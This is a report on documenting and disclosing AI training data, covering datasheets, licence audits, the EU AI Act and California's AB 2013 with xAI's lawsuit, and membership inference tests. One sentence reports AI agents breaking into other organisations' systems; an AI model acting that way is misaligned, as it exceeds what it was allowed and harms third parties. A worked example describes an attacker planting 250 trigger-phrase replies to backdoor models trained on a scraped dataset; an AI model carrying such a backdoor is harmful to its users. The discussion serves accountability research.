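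*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a documentation format developed at Google over two years. The template covers 31 topics, and different people fill in the parts they know best. It is for readers who decide whether and how to use a dataset, including reviewers who may never open the data. Participants in the studies for the paper also wanted to know about gaps, for example whether information was missing because nobody knew it or because the company considered it confidential.

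A single document can obscure who made each decision and when. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes five, modelled on the documents that software engineers write at successive stages of a project.

| Document | Main questions | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Who needs the data, for what uses, and what properties must it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
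| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? How will the team meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer |
| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and what did it fail to foresee? | Data creators and labellers |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet the requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
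| Maintenance plan | How will people find and fix errors and outdated material? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

Writing the design document first matters because people can easily justify a dataset after they have built it. For Pile-CC, a design document would have recorded the decision to treat pages popular on Reddit as the standard of quality, and a reviewer could then have objected before EleutherAI filtered the corpus.

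### Records for software to read

*Croissant* (2024) presents a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites already use for this purpose. A Croissant file has four layers, which cover general facts such as name and licence, the files that make up the dataset, the fields in each record, and the role of the data in machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. Search engines can use the file to find the dataset, and common machine-learning software can use it to load the data.

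Software can also write much of a Croissant file. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that does this for datasets, many of them medical, that their owners are not allowed to upload to a public site. The format has an extension for responsible-AI information, but the tool includes this information only if a person supplies it.

The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published provenance standards that cover the source, history and permitted uses of data that one business obtains from another. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that a full provenance record would also list the time, people and software involved at each step, along with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and anyone who receives the file can recompute it to check that nobody has altered the contents. A matching hash does not show that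 the contents were accurate or lawful to begin with.

### A datasheet for a scraped dataset

A graduate student scrapes 40,000 questions and replies from a home-repair forum and uses a commercial chatbot to tidy up the replies. She uploads the result to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing datasets and models, with a short datasheet:

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you create the dataset? | To train an assistant that answers questions about home repairs |
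| What does it contain? | 40,000 questions, each with the reply that got the most votes |
| How did you collect it? | By scraping a public forum between March and May 2026 |
| How did you process it? | Removed usernames; a chatbot corrected and shortened the replies |
| Does it contain errors or noise? | Some repeated questions |
| Under what licence do you distribute it? | MIT |
| Have third parties imposed restrictions? | The forum's terms allow non-commercial use only |
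| Who maintains it? | The creator, by email |

The MIT licence, a software licence, allows commercial use. But the student had no right to offer the forum's text on those terms, as the answer about third-party restrictions shows. A company that checked only the licence label would miss this.

The dataset also contains 250 replies with a trigger phrase, which an attacker posted on the forum. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, that many poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. The student answered the question about errors honestly, but none of her answers reveal these replies because she does not know about them. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant to prove what a dataset contains. A careless or dishonest creator could also have left out the forum's terms.

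### Missing and mistaken licences

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal experts, carried out the best-known audit of dataset licences. Mahari and colleagues report that it covered 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections used for fine-tuning. Annotators searched papers, code repositories and websites for the licence each dataset's creators chose, then compared it with the licence listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.

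Between 69% and 72% of the datasets had no licence listed, depending on the site. The annotators searched for licences themselves and found none for about 30%. They also judged that GitHub's licence information was too permissive for 29% of the datasets, Hugging Face's for 27% and Papers with Code's for 16%. These figures include datasets whose creators had imposed restrictions but whose pages listed no licence. Contributors had often mistaken a project's code licence for its data licence.

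The counts for Hugging Face show the consequences for a developer building a commercial product. The site labelled 462 of the datasets as available for commercial use. The annotators agreed in 176 cases, found no licence in 164, and found a licence limited to non-commercial or academic use in 122. A developer who trusted the labels would therefore have gone against the creators' stated terms for

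122 / 462 ≈ 26%

of these datasets. Some of the 122 are open to argument. The auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence, and those terms may not bind someone who merely downloads the output.

Even when a label matches the licence the creators chose, they may have had no right to choose it. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and checked the terms of their original sources. Measured in tokens, 21% of the text had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% came from datasets with at least one source whose terms ruled it out. For speech the shares were 26% and 78% of the hours, and for video 33% and 99%. The text datasets were for post-training, and many contained output from OpenAI's models,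 so the 99.8% does not apply to web text in general. It is also unclear how many of these terms a court would enforce.

Even permissive licences have conditions, and the MIT licence requires anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 1,015 datasets on Hugging Face with MIT or similar labels and found that 96.5% lacked the licence text. They argue that users of these datasets may not have the permission that the label implies. The practical risk is probably smaller than the percentage suggests, since a creator who picks an MIT label presumably wants people to reuse the data. The risk is more serious when the person who picked the label did not own the material.

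### Why records deteriorate

Records often get lost when people combine datasets. If someone adds the home-repair data to a collection of 300 datasets, the documentation for the student's answers may be reduced to one line in a table, and the next person to compile a dataset may cite only the collection. By the time of the first audit, so many original sources were missing from the records that volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them.

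More licence information is lost when developers turn datasets into models and products. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a licence text and copyright notice preserved the notice. Only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice from a properly documented model. According to *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), earlier research found that models also often carry a different licence from the datasets they were trained on.

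Mahari and colleagues designed software that produces a "data provenance card", which lists a dataset's sources, licences and creators and links to the original documents. These cards are easier to combine than datasheets. Someone compiling datasets can join 300 cards into one searchable file, whereas few people would read 300 datasheets. However, the software can only include information that somebody has already found.

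Creators also forget details if they write the record late. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset pages were most complete on uses, followed by motivation, and least complete on collection and processing. A creator can describe a dataset's uses at any time, but may not remember a year later which pages the scraper skipped. Creators may also expect readers to care more about uses, so the pattern is only weak evidence that late writing causes the gaps.

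A newer problem is that creators of synthetic datasets often don't say which model generated the data. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common source of synthetic text datasets was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. OpenAI has offered many models under that name. The subliminal-learning experiments suggest that the exact model can matter, but the student's datasheet mentions only "a chatbot". If researchers later discovered that one version of that chatbot had been misaligned, nobody could tell whether that version had written the replies in her dataset.

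### What the leading companies disclose

These audits covered datasets that anyone can download. Information about commercial models is harder to find, and even openly shared models often lack documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 pages of model documentation on Hugging Face. Only 44.2% of models had a model card, a short document describing a model's uses and limitations, and the cards' contents varied widely. Hugging Face hosts many amateur projects, so this figure is weak evidence of how well large companies document their models.

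The main source on large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It awards points for up to 100 kinds of disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report the latest edition, from December 2025, which scored 13 companies on their main models as of that May. Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquired its data, and five concern the properties of the data:

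| Company | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the averages would be 25% and 8%. The requirements were fairly modest. Companies could earn points for acquisition by naming their five largest sources of each kind, such as licensed data or conversations with users. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. Companies could earn points for properties by stating the dataset's size or mix of languages. They earned points for making these statements, whether or not anyone had checked them against the data.

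No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust the scores.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The fall is partly due to changes in the index, since the researchers made several requirements stricter and kept only nine indicators unchanged. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report when asked also fell, from 74% to 30%, which is a clearer sign that companies have become less willing to disclose.

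Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. They also point out that companies facing similar pressures scored anywhere from 0% to 100%, which suggests that managers have a choice. IBM may have had more to gain from disclosure than most. It sells mainly to businesses, and companies in the index that sell to businesses were consistently more open than those that sell to consumers.

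### Fully open models

The index leaves out nonprofit and academic developers, some of whom publish much more than most companies. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, are "fully open" models. Their developers publish the parameters, the training code, and either the training data or the means to reconstruct it. Outsiders can therefore compare the documentation with the data, which is impossible when a company only describes its sources.

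Olmo 3 and Apertus show that a developer can document a corpus of trillions of tokens, though not that a commercial company could do so with few drawbacks. Publishing a corpus means distributing copies of other people's work, which creates a separate legal risk and makes it easier for rights-holders to find their material. Competitors can also copy the published filters and data mixture. Apertus also honoured websites' opt-outs, even in crawls made before the sites had objected, and so gave up text that other developers were using.

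Developers that are open about their data also face criticism that secretive rivals avoid, as happened with LAION-5B and Pile-CC. If journalists and customers treat such cases as proof that open developers are unusually careless, other developers will have a reason to publish less.

### Does documentation change what developers do?

Supporters of documentation hope it will improve decisions as well as describe them. Pushkarna and colleagues offer some evidence from their work with 12 teams, which produced 22 Data Cards. While completing the cards, creators discovered ways to improve their datasets. In one case, they realised they should consider why a high percentage of values were marked as unknown. These examples come from the format's own designers, who had no comparison group, so they show that completing a card can lead creators to a useful question, but not how often this happens.

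The same research showed that documentation standards were low. The designers asked 30 experts at the company, all of whom created, used or reviewed datasets, for examples of excellent documentation. None could name any, although they quickly gave examples of bad documentation. Participants across the studies also found that documents meant to make datasets transparent were hard to understand, especially for people without technical training.

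Public scoring can influence what companies disclose, at least for a while. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while preparing their reports for that edition. But a year later, Meta's score had fallen by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its computing power and energy use. The scores also measure only what companies disclose, and a company could fully explain its choice of data without making a better one.

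Dataset creators had become more likely to license their data by 2023. In the Data Provenance Initiative's first audit, roughly 50% to 80% of the datasets from before 2022 had no licence, compared with 12% of those from 2023. Non-commercial licences also rose sharply, so creators seem to want more control over how others use their data. The auditors do not attribute the increase in licensing to any documentation format.

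Jewitt and colleagues found that 2.3% of datasets on Hugging Face included both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the permissively licensed applications they checked on GitHub. The licences were the same, so their complexity cannot explain the gap. Programmers have long had a convention of putting the licence in a separate file, and tools that check software look for that file. Dataset creators can just choose a label from a menu. This suggests that people keep better records when others regularly use those records, though programmers may also have more experience with licences.

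If that is right, attaching a consequence to missing information will probably help more than introducing another format. *Croissant Baker* reports that some publishers and reviewers have started to require machine-readable descriptions of datasets. Hugging Face could also refuse to list a dataset until its creator answers the question about third-party restrictions. The student would then have had to look up the forum's terms before choosing a licence, and software could have flagged the conflict with the MIT licence. An uncooperative creator could still type "none", so the site would also need to check a sample of the answers against the sources.

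## What must developers tell the public about their training data?

The EU and California both legally require AI developers to publish information about their training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of the data they trained them on. California's AB 2013 has required something similar from developers of generative AI since January 2026. Both laws apply to the companies behind the best-known chatbots, but allow them to leave out a lot of information.

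### The EU's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" that follows an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and explains how to complete it. The summary is mainly meant to help people use rights they already have under EU law, such as a publisher's copyright or an individual's right to data protection. The Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the training data is, and that researchers will use it to study risks.

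The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training, including both copyrighted and public-domain material. It excludes documents that a model only looks up while answering a question. Developers of open models must also publish a summary. A company that modifies another developer's model heavily enough to be legally considered the developer of the result must publish one too, but only for the data it added.

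| Part of the form | What the developer states | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each medium. For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact size, and each source's share |
| General character | Types of content, languages, and the month of the latest data | Regional and demographic details that are not readily available |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller ones |
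| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial deals with rights-holders, and for which media | The rights-holders and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not publicly known |
| Crawled data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the largest domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
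| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it, and a description of any others | How much it used, and for what purpose |
| Other sources | A description of, for example, scanned documents or the work of paid labellers | Details of individual items |
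| Opt-outs | How it respected website owners' refusals | |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it avoided or removed such material | How its filters work |

The size ranges are so wide that the 260-billion-token corpus from the poisoning experiments would fall in the same range as a corpus more than 30 times larger.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that kind that the developer used, measured after filtering. A developer that trains on 5 trillion tokens of public text therefore has to name each dataset that contributes more than

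0.03 × 5 trillion = 150 billion tokens

The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its influence on a model, though. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, half a billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI systems were enough to change how small models behaved. Those documents are now public, and a developer could train a commercial model on them without naming them.

The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights-holders signed the agreements and already know about them. This reasoning applies to a publisher that sold its archive, but not to the people who wrote the articles or to members of a forum whose owner sold their posts.

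The section on illegal content excludes "data selection practices", such as filtering to make a model more capable. A developer can therefore complete the form without mentioning the quality filters that determine most of what the model is trained on. A reader would not know if a filter had removed a third of the text in some dialect.

### Which websites make the list

The list of crawled domains is the most specific information the summary gives website owners. A developer must rank the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, then publish the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies need only publish the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

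Suppose a large company trains on a trillion tokens that its own crawler collected from 2 million domains. It has to list 200,000 of them. A small company with the same data would compare 5%, which is 100,000, with 1,000, and list 1,000. (The 5% figure only matters for a crawl of fewer than 20,000 domains.) Three of the sites might fare as follows:

| Site | Text used | Rank | On the large company's list? | On the small company's list? |
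|---|---|---|---|---|
| National discussion forum | 3 billion tokens | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Regional newspaper | 4.2 million tokens | 60,000 | Yes | No |
| Local historian's website | 60,000 tokens | 900,000 | No | No |

If the 1.8 million domains missing from the large company's list contributed an average of 90,000 tokens each, they would account for 162 billion tokens, or about 16% of the total. The list would then cover most of the text but only a tenth of the site owners. Some entries would also tell people little, because the form requires only names such as "example.com". A blog on a large hosting platform would be listed only under the platform's name.

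A larger gap is that the rule applies only to pages that the developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. Archives that others compiled, including Common Crawl's, count as public datasets. A company that downloaded the same trillion tokens from Common Crawl would name the archive, explain in general terms how it chose material from the archive, and list no domains. The newspaper with the flood article could look itself up in Common Crawl's index, but this would not show whether the article passed the company's filters.

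The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they trained on protected work from a domain that is not on the list.

### The confidential file and the regulator

Developers must also keep a technical file for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the AI Act requires the file to cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, how many data points there are, and how the developer looked for bias and unsuitable sources. The file must also give the main design choices and the reasons for them. The AI Office can demand this file, but the public has no right to see it. Developers of open models don't have to keep the file unless their models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the public summary.

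The duty to publish a summary started on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find. A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts a model on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

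The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The AI Office checks whether a developer has completed the form correctly, but not whether particular works were in the data. It leaves disputes about copyright and privacy to other authorities and the courts.

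The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report on requests about incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models, but she did not mention training data. Blankvoort and colleagues had warned in January that the AI Office might treat the summaries as a low priority, which would be understandable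 while it is investigating break-ins.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 has no template. Under the law, as described in Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), a developer posts a "high-level summary" on its own website that covers:

1. the sources or owners of its datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
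4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when it collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
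11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data

In some ways this law requires more than the EU form. Developers must address copyright directly and give a reason under the ninth topic. The law also applies to systems released as far back as January 2022, including free ones. But it does not specify how detailed the summary must be or require a list of websites.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity or aircraft operation, along with defence and national-security systems made available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies or open models.

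AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own and names no agency to enforce it. California's attorney general would probably have to rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law. Shen and colleagues note that the maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each missing summary as one violation, a company with 40 undocumented systems would owe up to $100,000. If it counted each affected user, the total could be far higher. Private citizens can sue only if the failure to disclose cost them money, and they can't collect these penalties. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer to break the law, because a full disclosure could give copyright owners evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. The state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the rule.

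Rights-holders have campaigned for more direct disclosure. AB 412, a bill introduced in the California Assembly in 2025, proposed letting copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their works. In Britain, the House of Lords voted several times in 2025 for a duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. The House of Commons rejected it each time, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required the government to report on the subject.

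### What companies published in California

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the summary, the company began collecting data around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok, lists similarly broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so".

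An illustrator who wanted to know whether one of these companies had used her drawings would learn almost nothing from such a summary, because she could already guess that the company had collected public material from the internet. Combining several systems in one summary also hides any differences in their training data, so a researcher who noticed that a new model behaved worse than the last could not tell whether the data had changed.

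It is unclear whether these summaries comply with the law. The attorney general had not issued guidance or started enforcement when Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It published its own summary the next day and said that this revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026, and xAI appealed.

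The appeal matters beyond training data because of xAI's argument about compelled speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from having to say things as well as from censorship. How much protection they get depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- *Strict scrutiny* normally applies when a law dictates what someone says. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and according to Lawfare, laws rarely survive this test.
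- *Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- *The most lenient test*, from a Supreme Court case called Zauderer, generally allows the government to require purely factual and uncontroversial information.

xAI wants strict scrutiny. It says that the law dictates the content of its speech and that California's interest in biased data makes the subject politically controversial. California says the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases or limitations may come from, so it wants the lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief in support of a relaxed standard, which argues that large technology companies control the information that the public needs about their systems.

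Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny because the summaries inform people who are deciding whether to use a product. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had cited a passage about biased datasets as the law's purpose. Bernal gave the passage little weight because it came from a trade-union federation that supported the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. He also wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest no consumer could use the information (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, because he had too little evidence to judge whether the law demanded more than necessary. xAI responds, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), that California's only stated interest was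 "consumer curiosity", which is not enough, and that the judge merely speculated that the state might find a better one later.

The consumer argument for disclosure looks weak if it depends on ordinary users reading training summaries before they choose a chatbot. It is stronger for businesses that buy AI systems and journalists who compare them, provided the summaries are detailed enough to compare.

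xAI's second argument is that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Trade secrets can count as property, and xAI's complaint describes datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The company says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had relied on generalities. It had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it had not claimed that its own were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

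Sokhansanj sees one point in xAI's favour. The law covers models released before it existed, and a company that built a dataset in 2022 could reasonably have expected to keep it secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without obvious harm. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to explain why an equally general summary would hurt it more.

The third argument is that the law is too vague to obey, because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty, and held that an incomplete list can still give fair warning. The objection to the open-ended list may be stronger. At the appeal hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

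The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, but a ruling on the First Amendment could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad win for xAI would threaten rules on AI safety disclosures in California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief opposing xAI, expects the courts to favour California. But according to Transformer, even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue, which could delay new rules.

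California's defence of AB 2013 may limit what the law can achieve. The state's lawyers answer the trade-secret claim by saying that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the court upholds the law for that reason, the state will find it harder to demand more detail from companies such as OpenAI.

### What companies published in the EU

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for EU summaries in January 2026, about five months after the duty began but before the AI Office could fine anyone. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, although several major developers had released updated models since the duty began. They cite replies to the news outlet Euractiv from Google and OpenAI, which both said they were working on understanding the requirements. Mistral did not reply.

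The researchers found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They assessed these on 242 measures, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. The measures cover "transparency", meaning whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness", meaning whether readers can find and understand it.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
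|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

When asked in the Phi-4 document whether it had used public data, Microsoft said that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. It also left out the section on user data. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, so it may not have intended it as one.

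The scores mostly measure how well a developer completed the form. Bria AI scored highly with a document that discloses little, because it trained its model only on licensed data and the form requires very little information about such data. The other high scores show that a small team can complete the form, but those developers rely heavily on public datasets and have few secrets to protect. A company with licensing deals, its own crawlers and millions of users has more to describe and could lose more by disclosing it.

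The summaries were hard to find. The Commission tells developers to publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, but there is no central register, so the researchers had to search company websites, model pages and technical reports. One summary was a file on Google Drive.

### Why disclosure can fail

Shen and colleagues attribute the weakness of these laws to three gaps. The specification gap is between what a law is supposed to achieve and the information it requires. The enforcement gap is between what the law requires and what anyone checks. The impact gap is between publishing information and changing what developers do.

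To show the specification gap, they rank disclosures from a description of the data to full access and match them to people's questions:

| What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| A description of the data | Did the company train on personal information? |
| Answers about particular items | Did it train on my book? |
| A large random sample | Does the data represent the people who will use the system? |
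| The full dataset | All of these, and questions nobody has thought of yet |

AB 2013 and the EU summary mostly provide descriptions of training data. Copyright owners need to know whether a developer used particular works, but neither law requires developers to disclose this. The EU's domain list helps somewhat, since owners of larger sites can learn from it that a developer used some of their content, though not which pages.

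The same gap affects anyone trying to understand a model's behaviour. Developers completing the EU form must identify the model that generated any synthetic data, but need not state when particular data entered training or how closely the data resembled their safety tests. The synthetic data section excludes existing data that a model has cleaned or enriched, so a chatbot that tidied up forum replies might go unmentioned.

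Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with food labels, the usual model for "nutrition facts" about AI. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later abandoned random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, even though it had staff scientists and could test products in a laboratory. A regulator with only the finished AI model is in a worse position, because a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it. Technical tests can sometimes detect particular items in the training data, but they can't confirm that a developer's description of the data is complete. The EU is better placed than California to enforce disclosure, because it has a standard form, a designated regulator and large fines.

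Food labels also illustrate the impact gap. When US law began to require sesame on allergen labels, some manufacturers responded by adding sesame to their products and declaring it. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer safe foods than before. Similarly, an AI developer could declare that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material, which is true of almost any large web corpus, without changing its practices. Customers who objected might have no alternative if every good model had been trained on similar data. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others.

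### Contents and reasons

Orr argues that even a more detailed list of contents wouldn't be enough, because people need to know why a developer included something before they can contest the decision. He adds that dataset documentation tends to turn a messy series of decisions into a tidy story after the fact, so readers can't see that the developer could have chosen differently. Pile-CC's history supports him, since a summary could have accurately listed Common Crawl as the source without revealing that a preference for pages popular on Reddit determined what was kept.

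Orr's criticism fits the EU form better than the California law, which requires developers to say how datasets serve a system's purpose and why they processed the data. But a developer can answer both questions with a phrase such as "to improve quality". Orr dismisses lists of contents too quickly. A newspaper that finds its domain in a summary can take that evidence to a lawyer, whatever the developer's reasons were.

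Developers reply that disclosing details would help competitors and invite lawsuits. The first objection is weak for a list of sources, since rivals already know that everyone uses news sites and public code. It is stronger for the reasons behind a developer's data choices, because a rival who knew why some texts were repeated and others discarded could skip months of expensive experiments. Developers therefore have the best case for keeping secret the information that would do most for accountability. The objection about lawsuits is harder to accept, because one stated purpose of the EU summary is to help people enforce their rights.

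One way around the conflict is to give the reasons to a regulator and the contents to the public, as the AI Act does with its confidential file. The public then has to trust the AI Office to ask for the file and to recognise bad reasons in it. For safety decisions, such as when to stop testing a model, Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, instead proposes a public classification that would make a company's choices visible without dictating them. For training data, such a classification could cover whether the developer tuned its quality filter to benchmark scores and whether it trained on material that resembled its safety tests, both of which a company could disclose without naming its sources.

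## How can an outsider check what a model was trained on?

A newspaper will rarely learn from a public summary whether a developer used its flood article, and it cannot check what the developer chose to disclose. It can look for traces of the article in the finished model, plant a marker in its pages before a crawler copies them, or try to get access to the training data.

### Testing the model's loss

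Training lowers a model's loss on each document in the corpus, so the model should later predict a document slightly better than if the developer had left it out. Membership inference tests for this difference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic problem of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. They treated it as a privacy risk, because merely appearing in a hospital discharge dataset can reveal something about a person.

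For a document *x*, the ideal test computes

score(x) = L₀(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's average loss per token on the document, and L₀(x) is the loss the same model would have had without training on that document. A high score is evidence that the document was in the data. L₀ normally can't be measured, because no one has trained the same model without the document. Testers estimate it from another model, or from how much ordinary file compression shrinks the text. Some ignore L₀ and treat a low loss alone as suspicious, but such tests mostly identify text that is easy to predict. Nearly all of these methods need the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which a chatbot that returns only text does not provide.

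Early tests of whether a document was in a language model's training data performed poorly. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five such tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and a known training corpus. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random document from the training data scores higher than a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. No test exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. This is partly because developers usually train on most documents only about once, and partly because new documents share a lot of wording with old ones. About a third of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles held out of the corpus also appeared in it.

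*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined whether stronger tests would do better. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on different random samples of the same corpus, then compared each document's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. No newspaper could afford such a test, and its AUC still stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

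Studies from 2026 found similar results. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no attack significantly better than chance on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters when the documents inside and outside the training data were properly comparable. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. Detection became easier as model size increased to 13 billion parameters, but not beyond that. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other material, so the average is a poor guide to how well the methods would detect a news article.

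### What one positive result is worth

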